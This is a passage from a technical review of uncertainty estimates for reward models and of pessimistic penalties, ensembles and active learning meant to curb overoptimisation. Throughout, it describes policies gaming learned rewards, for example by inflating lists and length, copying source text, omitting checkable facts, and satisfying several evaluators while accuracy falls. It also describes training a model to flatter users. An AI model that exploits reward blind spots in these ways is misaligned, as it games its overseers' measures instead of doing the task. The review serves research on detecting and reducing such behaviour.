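However, the ranking score has a serious weakness, because deleting the error bars can raise it. Without them, no intervals would overlap, every prediction would count as confident, and the score would be 800/840 − 200/360, or 0.40, which is higher than with the informative error bars. RewardUQ acknowledges that with α = 1 and no error bars, the score depends only on accuracy, and it presents α = 0.2 as a compromise. When choosing the settings for each method, it also rejected those with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, but a perfectly calibrated model with no error bars would pass both checks. With α = 0, the example scores 0.28 with its error bars and 0 without them, so this version tests the error bars better, but it ignores accuracy.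 Reporting all four counts avoids having to choose a value of α.

### What RewardUQ found

RewardUQ, published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods for reward models among the work described here. It tested ensembles of small heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian last layer. The base models were Qwen 3 general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already fine-tuned as reward models.

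The researchers chose the settings for each method using UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. They also trained models on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested every model on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads, which use a fixed embedding, did much better with Skywork models. With general-purpose Qwen models, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can change the embedding.

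This pattern suggests that much of the quality of an error bar comes from the embedding used to compute it, and *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work chose a poor starting point. However, the Skywork models were trained on far more comparisons, so the benchmark may have been closer to their training data. The results don't show how much of their advantage would remain for kinds of preference missing from that data.

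Larger models brought diminishing returns because they were more overconfident. Their confident correct predictions increased faster than their confident errors decreased. Calibration was broadly similar across methods, with an expected calibration error mostly below 0.10 and a bound error mostly below 0.04. The main exception was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the bound error rose sharply.

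The methods' ranking may depend partly on the width of their intervals, because narrow intervals can improve the ranking score and RewardUQ didn't use the same multiplier β for every method. A fairer comparison would adjust each method so that the same share of its predictions counts as confident.

RewardUQ didn't test any method inside reinforcement learning. The researchers left this out on purpose, because the details of policy training would have made it hard to tell which differences came from the uncertainty estimates. Their ranking of methods therefore applies to pre-existing replies.

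### Gleave and Irving's ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022) reported a discouraging result in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles of reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer. They then fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons, weighted differently for each member.

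The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was much less useful. When Gleave and Irving used this disagreement to choose which comparisons to have labelled, up to a total of 4,096, the resulting models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing the comparisons with probabilities closest to 0.5 didn't help either, possibly because people often disagree about such pairs, which makes the labels noisy.

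These failures could have had other causes, such as the rule for choosing comparisons, or a dataset in which every comparison was about equally informative. To test the uncertainty directly, Gleave and Irving needed to know the correct probability for each pair. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as correct, and drew new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on some of these labels and measured how far each prediction was from the probability they had assumed correct.

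The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Weighting the data differently for each member made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets developers train with fewer labels, but it also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested that pretraining several language models or using much larger ensembles might help.

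Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this explanation in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each group were about equally accurate on held-out data.

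The differences appeared when one of these models picked the best of several replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choices much more highly than models from other runs did, and this gap persisted in the larger models. When choosing the best of 16 replies, two models from different runs disagreed more than half the time. An ensemble whose members all start from the same pretrained model would therefore miss many of the errors that a more varied ensemble could reveal, as Gleave and Irving had suspected.

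The low correlation is weaker evidence, because even perfect error bars would fall well short of 1. *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of policies, calculates the highest possible value for a related measure. Suppose the error bars give exactly the right variance v for every input and the errors are normally distributed. The ordinary correlation between the variance and the squared error is then:

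correlation = √( Var(v) / (3 Var(v) + 2 mean(v)²) )

If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the predicted variance v and the squared error can't exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58, even when every prediction of v is correct, because a single error is partly luck. If the standard deviation of v is half its mean, the correlation is only 0.30. Gleave and Irving used a rank correlation and a different measure of error, so these figures don't apply to their result, but luck also limits the correlation they could find.

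*POETS* also provides some evidence that an ensemble can still be useful when its members share a network. Its policies share most of their weights, yet the correlation averaged between 0.47 and 0.50 on three drug design tasks. There, a program scores every proposed molecule, and the ensemble keeps learning from the new scores. Reward models for human values rarely get such frequent and consistent feedback.

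Later work therefore supports the explanation in Gleave and Irving's paper but weakens the broader claim that ensembles built from one pretrained model can't work. Many researchers have continued to build such ensembles, and in some of them the members share more of the model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten heads on one frozen model, with 20,480 trainable weights in total, whereas Gleave and Irving let every weight change.

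### New topics and styles

Good results on one dataset may not carry over to another, as the URL benchmark showed for images, so developers should also test on whole topics or styles of writing left out of training. For example, a reward model trained on advice and factual questions could be tested on fiction, or on the same replies rewritten as lists. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the share of confident predictions should fall as well. If that share stays at 32%, the uncertainty estimate has failed, because it doesn't reflect that the material is unfamiliar.

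Averages can hide this failure. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for many comparisons on two topics, and the predictions come true 95% of the time on one topic and 65% on the other. If the topics are equally common, 80% come true overall and the ECE is zero. Measuring the ECE of each topic and then averaging is better, but three topics at 0.02 and one at 0.30 still average 0.09, so the worst topic's ECE is the most informative figure.

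The change of topic must also be large enough to cause more errors. Gleave and Irving tested their models on summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, but accuracy was nearly the same on both. Their 417-million-parameter model agreed with labellers on 61.8% of the Reddit pairs and 61.4% of the news pairs. Good calibration on the news pairs therefore doesn't show that the error bars would widen when the model starts to fail.

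*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) used competition mathematics to study process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The models consistently overestimated that chance, especially when a weaker language model was solving the problem. The paper's own correction removed most of the bias. Several standard corrections performed poorly on recent competition problems unlike those used to fit them, so success on familiar problems does not show that a correction will work on new ones.

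### Replies found by search

Optimisation is the hardest test of an uncertainty estimate because it selects unusual replies, while held-out comparisons contain typical ones. If the optimiser also penalises uncertainty, it will favour replies with high scores and narrow error bars. Some of these will be excellent, but others will be bad replies whose scores and error bars are both wrong.

Suppose 1% of the replies a policy can produce are so overrated that they outscore every good reply. The error bars are wide for 95% of these, and the developers discard any reply with a wide error bar. Only one reply in 2,000 is then both overrated and accepted, so the error bars would look excellent on a random sample. If the developers pick the highest-scoring of 100 replies, they have about a 5% chance of picking an overrated one. If they pick the highest-scoring of 10,000, the chance is over 99%.

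A team can optimise against the score by different amounts and have an independent judge rate replies from each stage. The actual errors will probably grow as optimisation continues, so the error bars should widen too. If they stay narrow while the errors grow, the uncertainty estimate fails the test. The team should then repeat the test with the uncertainty included in the objective, because optimisation will then favour replies for which both the score and the uncertainty estimate are wrong.

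When Eisenstein and colleagues optimised policies, their reward models disagreed more as training went on, especially if they came from different pretraining runs, so an ensemble's error bars would have widened on average. But all the members rewarded some of the same bad habits. In one task, about 8% of the replies in the training data were lists, but after optimisation against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. In another, summaries doubled in length. In a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

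The researchers argue that ensembles can measure uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extend the same trend. They warn that dropout may have the same problem, because it also doesn't account for distance from the training data.

Math problems have known answers, so researchers can check whether accuracy rises with the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy several evaluator models at once. Accuracy on school-level problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the combined reward kept rising. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the decline, because the language model found strategies that scored well with all of them.

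Passing this test shows only that a particular search didn't find a failure. A longer search, a more capable policy or a different training method may still find one, so the team should always report how much optimisation it used alongside the result.

### After further training

Error bars can also go out of date when developers fine-tune the language model. In the two-axis example of a Bayesian last layer, the uncertainty was 0.1 along the axis that the comparisons had tested and 1 along the other. Fine-tuning might move familiar replies from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With the old evidence matrix H, the uncertainty of the familiar replies would rise to 1, and any unfamiliar replies now at (1, 0) would get 0.1. The developers would have to recalculate H and repeat the earlier tests. One sign of this problem is that a cut-off that used to catch most errors now misses many of them.

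Further training can also change a policy's confidence in its own answers. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to flatter users would harm its calibration. He trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 3,000 trivia questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing and −1 for disagreeing, with a bonus for words such as "definitely". He trained a second copy on the correct answers and gave a third no extra training.

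On 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error was 0.097 for the untrained model, 0.099 for the one trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the one trained to agree. If training had no effect on calibration, a difference as large as the one between the untrained model and the one trained to agree would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The result doesn't support the word "collapse" in the paper's title, and Sahoo largely acknowledges this by calling the effect directional but not statistically significant.

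Sahoo's experiment doesn't show that flattery is harmless to calibration either. The training may have been too weak to change the model's behaviour. In a check before training, the model corrected the user in two of three cases, and the main evidence that training changed this is a small rise in the training loss. The experiment also used only one model, and Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

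Sahoo also used 200 of the questions to correct each model's probabilities and tested the result on the other 800. The ECE fell to 0.042 for the model trained to agree and 0.037 for the one trained on correct answers, and he interprets this gap as a lasting effect of the flattery reward. But the untrained model had the worst ECE, 0.060. Using 300 questions for the correction instead of 200 also raised the ECE of the model trained to agree to 0.065, a change much larger than the gap.

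Two other papers suggest that the effect of training depends on what it rewards. According to *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), rewarding only correct answers can make a model's confidence less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for accurate confidence and found that this improved calibration much more than only prompting the model to think about its uncertainty. These studies measured the policy's confidence on tasks with known answers, so a reward model's error bars need their own test after each round of training.

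### What can stand in for the truth

All these tests compare the score with a reference. In mathematics the reference can be the correct answer, but nobody has a list of correct scores for human values, so each test uses a substitute that can hide some errors.

The most common test compares the uncertainty estimate with more judgements from the same sort of people who provided the training data. This shows only whether a reward model can predict labellers' judgements, so a model that has learned to reward replies that merely seem honest could still pass. Collecting many judgements of each pair of replies helps to measure how much labellers disagree, but doesn't reveal mistakes that most of them share.

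Another reward model can supply unlimited judgements, as it did for Gao and colleagues and for Gleave and Irving, but its mistakes are then treated as correct answers. If the tested model was trained on the same data, it may repeat those mistakes and look more accurate than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this when they evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on them. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further optimisation made replies worse.

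A judge with different training data can still share preferences with the model it tests. Eisenstein and colleagues used a small version of PaLM 2 as the policy for one of their tasks, so the large version, used as the judge, may have favoured the policy's style. RewardUQ chose its settings on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from AI feedback, so a method could do well there by predicting what an AI system prefers. Agreement among several AI judges is weak evidence if they were all trained on similar text.

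Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Developers can let a policy optimise against a learned score and use the correct answers only for testing. This shows whether the score's error bars widen when the policy begins to exploit it. However, a method that succeeds in mathematics may fail on tact or fairness, where people disagree and the meaning of their feedback is uncertain.

To test an estimate of uncertainty about what feedback means, developers could write pairs of replies, some containing invented facts, and train a reward model on the choices of labellers who can't check the facts. Fact-checkers would then score the replies, and the error bars should be wide for convincing falsehoods. Narrow error bars would show that the method had treated "seems honest" as the only possible meaning of the feedback. The test covers only misunderstandings that developers thought to include,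 but it can expose an error that all the labellers share, which collecting more comparisons from them can't.

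## Penalising uncertain rewards during training and selection

Developers can use error bars that have passed some of these tests to change what a policy learns. The usual approach, called pessimism, lowers a reply's reward in proportion to the uncertainty about that reward. The policy then gains less from replies that the reward model may have overrated. Developers can also use the lowered rewards to choose among finished replies.

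### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of an ensemble into one reward:

mean rule: the average of the members' scores

minimum rule: the lowest of the members' scores

variance rule: average − λ × variance

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score a reply at +2 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 1.2, the minimum is −2, and the sample variance is 2.84, so with λ = 0.5 the variance rule gives −0.22. A second reply that all ten members score at 1 ranks below the first under the mean rule but above it under the minimum and variance rules.

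Averaging the ensemble members' scores isn't pessimistic, because a single member that greatly overrates a reply still raises the average. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the reply, but a single mistaken low score can then give a good reply a low reward. The penalty also grows with the size of the ensemble. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below, even though the extra members may have learned from the same comparisons.

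The minimum and variance rules require the members' scores to have a common zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues used the same centring penalty as *RewardUQ*.

### One formula for all three

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that the three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula:

adjusted reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

Here r is the score, E is the average over the ensemble, and b is a positive number. A smaller b means more pessimism.

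To derive the formula, let p be the distribution of the members' scores. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with any other distribution Q to make the reply look bad, but who pays b times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adjusted reward is the lowest total he can reach:

minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + b KL(Q‖p)

Now define a distribution that gives more weight to low scores:

Q\*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/b) / Z, where Z = E[exp(−r/b)]

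Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −b log(Q\*(r)/p(r)) − b log Z. If we put this into the opponent's total, the terms with p cancel:

E_Q[r] + b KL(Q‖p) = b KL(Q‖Q\*) − b log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The opponent therefore minimises the total by choosing Q\*, which gives −b log Z.

If b is very large, the penalty for changing the weights stops the opponent from changing them, and the formula gives the mean. If b is close to zero, he can put all the weight on the lowest score with almost no penalty, and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the mean minus 1/(2b) times the variance, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2b).

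For the reply with eight scores of +2 and two of −2, the results are:

| b | Opponent's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −1.60 | −4.49 |

The two methods nearly agree when b is 5. When b is 0.25, the variance rule gives a reward of −4.49, which is below every member's score. No reweighting of the ten scores could produce an average that low, so the approximation fails. For this reply, that happens whenever b is below about 0.44.

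The variance rule also penalises unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones. Suppose one member gives a reply 1,000 and the other nine give it 0. With b = 1, the exact formula gives 0.11, so the high score has almost no effect. The variance rule gives −49,900, so the policy would learn to strongly avoid the reply, even though nine members score it as ordinary.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate from five scores than the variance, which already has a relative error of about 71%. A small ensemble may also contain no dissenting member. If each member has a 20% chance of giving the disputed reply a low score, all five will score it at +2 about a third of the time, and then neither rule will lower its reward.

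They suggest setting b to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which saves developers from tuning a separate setting. They acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles and needn't be equal, and they report no experiments. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in some training runs, which would make λ equal to 50. But when they measured how the members' disagreement changed during training, they set λ to 0.1, so the suggested default might be much too pessimistic in practice.

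The same paper derives an optimistic version, b log E[exp(r/b)], by treating the reward as evidence that a reply is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. For the disputed reply with b = 1, this gives 1.78, higher than the mean. So Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't require pessimism. The case for pessimism depends on the expectation that optimisation will favour overrated replies.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

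Coste and colleagues used nearly the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgement. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels deliberately made wrong to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with the average single model. With the noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 70%. Overoptimisation did not occur under the minimum or variance rules, but it did occur under the mean rule when the labels were noisy.

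Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which had no notable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, and this much larger penalty noticeably reduced the final gold score.

With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times under the variance rule. The gold scores indicated that quality had improved, so the low disagreement probably did not come from the policy finding replies that all the members overrated.

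Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They compared ensembles of five reward models from one pretraining run with ensembles of five from different pretraining runs. For summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
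| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining runs | 90% |

These figures are for the mean rule, which was usually the best or close to it. The minimum rule was worse overall, although it and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task. How the members differed therefore seems to have mattered more than the rule for combining their scores.

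In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the policy's reward kept rising. This was most common with single reward models. When an ensemble combined reward models from different pretraining runs, it happened only with the smallest models, though PaLM 2 was a stricter judge.

Ensembles didn't prevent the extra lists and longer summaries described earlier, because every member rewarded them. The policy also copied more from the original post, roughly doubling the length of the longest sequence of characters that the summary and post shared in order. The human comparisons slightly favoured copying, and all the members learned this preference, which optimisation then exaggerated.

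The use of a gold model may explain part of the difference between the two papers. If the gold model also gives higher scores to lists, a policy that writes too many of them counts as improved. Eisenstein and colleagues could notice such habits by comparing the policy's replies with those that people had preferred.

Later work tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on one shared language model with three full reward models, and found that the heads, like the full models, counteracted the decline in gold score seen with a single reward model. A comparison described in *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, found that LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than linear heads. This is consistent with the limits of heads that share one embedding.

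### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses some errors. Suppose the error of member j is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every member and uⱼ is that member's own. With J members:

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared error c appears in the first line but not in the second. Adding members removes more and more of the individual errors, but has no effect on the shared one. If the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ, an ensemble reduces error only as much as a smaller number of independent members would:

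effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, ten members are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no ensemble can be worth more than 2.

High disagreement can also be harmless. If the members' errors are large but independent, most of them cancel in the average. The variance rule will still subtract a large penalty from a fairly accurate score.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member scores a reply 1.2, its true value may be 1.2, or it may be −1 with a shared error of 2.2. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a fact-checker's report. A single stronger AI judge is a weak substitute, because its mistakes look exactly like errors that all the members share. They recommend using two outside references with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

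The shared error becomes more important as developers search more widely. For the highest-scoring of K replies, and for light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that:

average overestimate ≤ constant + √(2v log K)

The constant is an offset shared by every reply to the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the average's error. If each member's errors have a variance of 1 and ρ is 0.5, using ten members instead of one lowers the square-root term from 3.03 to 2.25 when K is 100. With ten members, raising K to 10,000 increases the term to 3.18, which more than cancels the improvement. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual overestimate may be smaller.

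### Reducing the influence of uncertain replies in training

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards. Training makes a reply more likely if it has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Pan and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. One of four replies gives useful advice and scores 8.0. Another is long, repetitive and full of bold text, but the reward model gives it 20.0. That one unreliable score raises the group mean to 9.0, which gives the good reply an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one +1.66, so training discourages the good reply.

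Their June 2026 method treats the width of each reply's prediction interval as a measure of noise. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and calls the remainder the signal variance. The new advantage is:

advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + reply's noise variance)] × (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

Suppose the verbose reply's score has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the other three scores have none. The average noise variance is 25, which leaves a signal variance of about 18.9. The verbose reply's advantage falls to 0.40, but the good reply's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.23, because the method still uses the inflated group mean of 9.0. The method therefore encourages the verbose reply less but still penalises the good one. Giving uncertain rewards less weight in the mean would address both problems.

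The method can also remove most of what the policy could learn from a prompt. If the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the rewards, the signal variance drops almost to zero, and so do the advantages of all replies with some noise. Pan and colleagues make this more likely by dividing the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to estimate the standard deviation of the noise. They should divide half the width if the noise is normally distributed, as they assume, so their noise variance is four times too large.

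The abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment, but the paper's results measure only how well the method predicts ratings on existing replies. On the half of a helpfulness dataset where each method's uncertainty was lowest, the new method explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. The researchers leave broader tests of policy training to future work, so the case for using these weights in GRPO is still mostly theoretical.

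*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the weight of a reward when the model is highly uncertain or human raters disagree strongly. Multiplying rewards by a discount requires care with negative scores, since halving a reward of −2 raises it to −1. In image generation, GARDO penalises rewards when the reward model is uncertain about them, and the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) credits it with reducing the exploitation of blind spots. According to *RewardUQ*, some developers discard uncertain samples instead of penalising them.

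The 2024 talk *Towards Reliable Alignment* proposed that a policy should change less where the reward is uncertain. The proposal was motivated by an experiment in which ten independently trained reward models disagreed considerably about a harmless answer to a question about Superman.

### Choosing among finished replies

Best-of-n sampling can use pessimism without any policy training. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar each reply is to the reward model, using one reward model and a small second network. They train the second network on typical replies to predict the numbers inside one layer of the reward model. Its predictions should be accurate for familiar replies and poor for unusual ones, so they use the error as the penalty:

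adjusted score = r − λ × ‖predicted numbers − actual numbers‖²

This method requires no ensemble or additional human labels. It also uses the reward model's representation, which most penalties for uncertain scores treat as exact. However, it only measures whether that representation resembles those seen in training, so it can miss distinctions the representation has lost.

Yu and colleagues generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter language model. They trained the second network only on answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and then tested it on two other sets as well. The accuracy of the chosen answers with 512 candidates was:

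| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, so the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two sets, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The reward model was evidently a poor guide there, and much of the benefit may have come from avoiding unfamiliar answers. That could work well in maths if a model's typical answers are often correct, but the most typical advice about a friend's novel may not be the best.

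The prediction target also mattered. When Yu and colleagues had the second network predict the outputs of a random network instead, their best accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was 74.9%.

Other selection methods do less to identify which scores are unreliable. Soft best-of-n draws a reply at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely, so a single overestimate doesn't always decide the choice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. Favouring high scores too strongly led to choosing overestimated options, while choosing almost evenly wasted useful information. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

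Developers can also be cautious about how many replies (n) they generate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the average quality that each value of n would produce and accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates when choosing n. Compared with picking the n with the highest estimated quality, this led to fewer choices that were worse than the original policy. The method protects against generating too many replies, but doesn't identify which replies have misleading scores.

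### What pessimism costs

Pessimism can reject a good reply because it is unusual. For the question about the friend's novel, a reply might suggest asking her what kind of comments she would find useful. If labellers have rarely compared such replies, its estimated reward may have a wide error bar, and its adjusted score may therefore be low. In best-of-n sampling, the user loses one good answer, but in training the policy may stop producing such replies, so nobody judges them and the uncertainty remains.

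The penalty also lowers scores by more than is needed to correct for the optimizer's curse. In an earlier example, a reply with a score of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 3 had a corrected value of 0.3. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which ranks it below a reply known to be worth −1. The extra penalty makes sense if the error bars are probably too narrow, or if a bad reply does much more harm than a good one does good. Otherwise, the developer gets less value on average.

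*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, outside language models, uncertainty penalties require careful tuning and can restrict exploration. It proposes instead training a range of policies with different amounts of pessimism and choosing between them according to the situation.

Pessimism does not help when all the members are confidently wrong. If all ten score a convincing falsehood at 1.2, each of the three rules also gives it 1.2, as does the exact formula for every value of b. The penalty may even favour the falsehood. Suppose an honest reply has a mean score of 1.5 and a variance of 1. The mean rule would choose the honest reply, but with λ = 0.5 the variance rule would lower its score to 1.0 and choose the falsehood. As with realizability, the problem is that the set of hypotheses does not include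 the correct reading.

### A KL penalty or a better reward model

A KL penalty restricts how far the policy moves from its starting point, whether or not the reward for moving is reliable. With a penalty of weight b, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/b). For the disputed reply with b = 1, the probability before rescaling would be multiplied by 7.4 using the reward from one of the eight enthusiastic members, by 3.3 using the mean reward, and by 0.63 using the pessimistic reward. The KL penalty alone limits the increase, but only the pessimistic reward lowers the reply's probability relative to that of an ordinary reply with a reward of 0.

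Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move when there is strong evidence for an improvement, but a KL penalty doesn't take that evidence into account. The penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model may not be accurate. For example, if the reward model was trained on comparisons of another language model's replies, it may be unreliable even for the policy's ordinary replies. A KL penalty can also fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The minimum rule would prevent that failure as long as at least one member of the ensemble didn't share the extreme error.

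The KL penalty is still useful because it needs no uncertainty estimate, so it applies even to replies that all the ensemble members overrate. Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest combining it with the ensemble, using a much smaller KL penalty than a single reward model would need.

A better reward model reduces the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models overoptimise less, and *RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point affected results more than the uncertainty method did. Better reward models can also be combined with ensembles, which still helped when Coste and colleagues used more data or reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. But an ensemble needs more computation than one of its members, so a fair comparison should be with a single model several times as large as each member.

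Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single member, but Hahami and colleagues point out that it no longer provides the disagreement needed for a penalty. *UMM-RM* warns that single reward models can still inherit systematic biases, and Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles show that using several models doesn't remove these biases either, because the members can share them. To correct a preference for lists, for instance, developers would need comparisons in which the list is the worse reply, and these would improve a single reward model as well as an ensemble.

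## Using uncertainty to decide when to ask people or defer to them

Developers need more human judgements to reduce uncertainty, because penalising uncertain replies leaves it unchanged. Since people's time is limited, developers can use error bars to choose which comparisons to ask people about, which is called active learning. An AI system could also use its error bars to decide when to let a person overrule it.

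### Which comparisons to label

Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores two pairs of replies. For the first pair, all ten predict that 50% of people will prefer reply A. For the second, five predict 10% and five predict 90%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the second, where the models disagree, is worth asking a person about. If a labeller chooses A for that pair, Bayes' rule gives the models that predicted 90% nine times the weight of the others, and the average prediction rises to 82%. For the first pair, either answer leaves the weights unchanged.

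A developer who looks only for near-ties would treat the two pairs as equally useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) nonetheless argues for choosing pairs with small differences in reward, because they are the most ambiguous. The Bayesian last layer shows what is right about this. If d is the difference between the two embeddings, one comparison provides information about the weights roughly in proportion to:

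p(1 − p) × dᵀH⁻¹d

The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a near-tie: it is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%. The other factor is the epistemic variance of the gap between the scores. In the earlier two-axis example, this variance was 0.01 along the axis that comparisons had tested and 1 along the untested axis. The product is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 for a near-tie along the tested axis. For a pair along the untested axis with a predicted probability of 90%, it is 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which is 36 times as large. Near-ties are therefore better questions only among pairs with similar epistemic variance.

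This advantage depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are. Gleave and Irving's ensembles, whose disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, did no better than random choice.

### Savings with simulated labellers

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), reports more encouraging results from a test of four ways of choosing questions. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 replies, and the method being tested picked two to compare. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro acted as the labeller. Its choices were noisy, and it made the same choice only about 62% of the time when a comparison was repeated. The researchers updated the learned reward model after every 32 comparisons. For the methods that used uncertainty, this model was an ensemble of ten small heads on a fixed embedding.

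The passive method picked two replies at random. Boltzmann exploration favoured replies with high scores and did not use uncertainty. Infomax picked the pair for which the ensemble's predicted preference varied most. Double Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and took the reply it scored highest. It then drew other members until one scored a different reply highest.

The last two methods can ask very different questions. Suppose two ensemble members give four replies these scores:

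| Reply | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | −5 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −3 |

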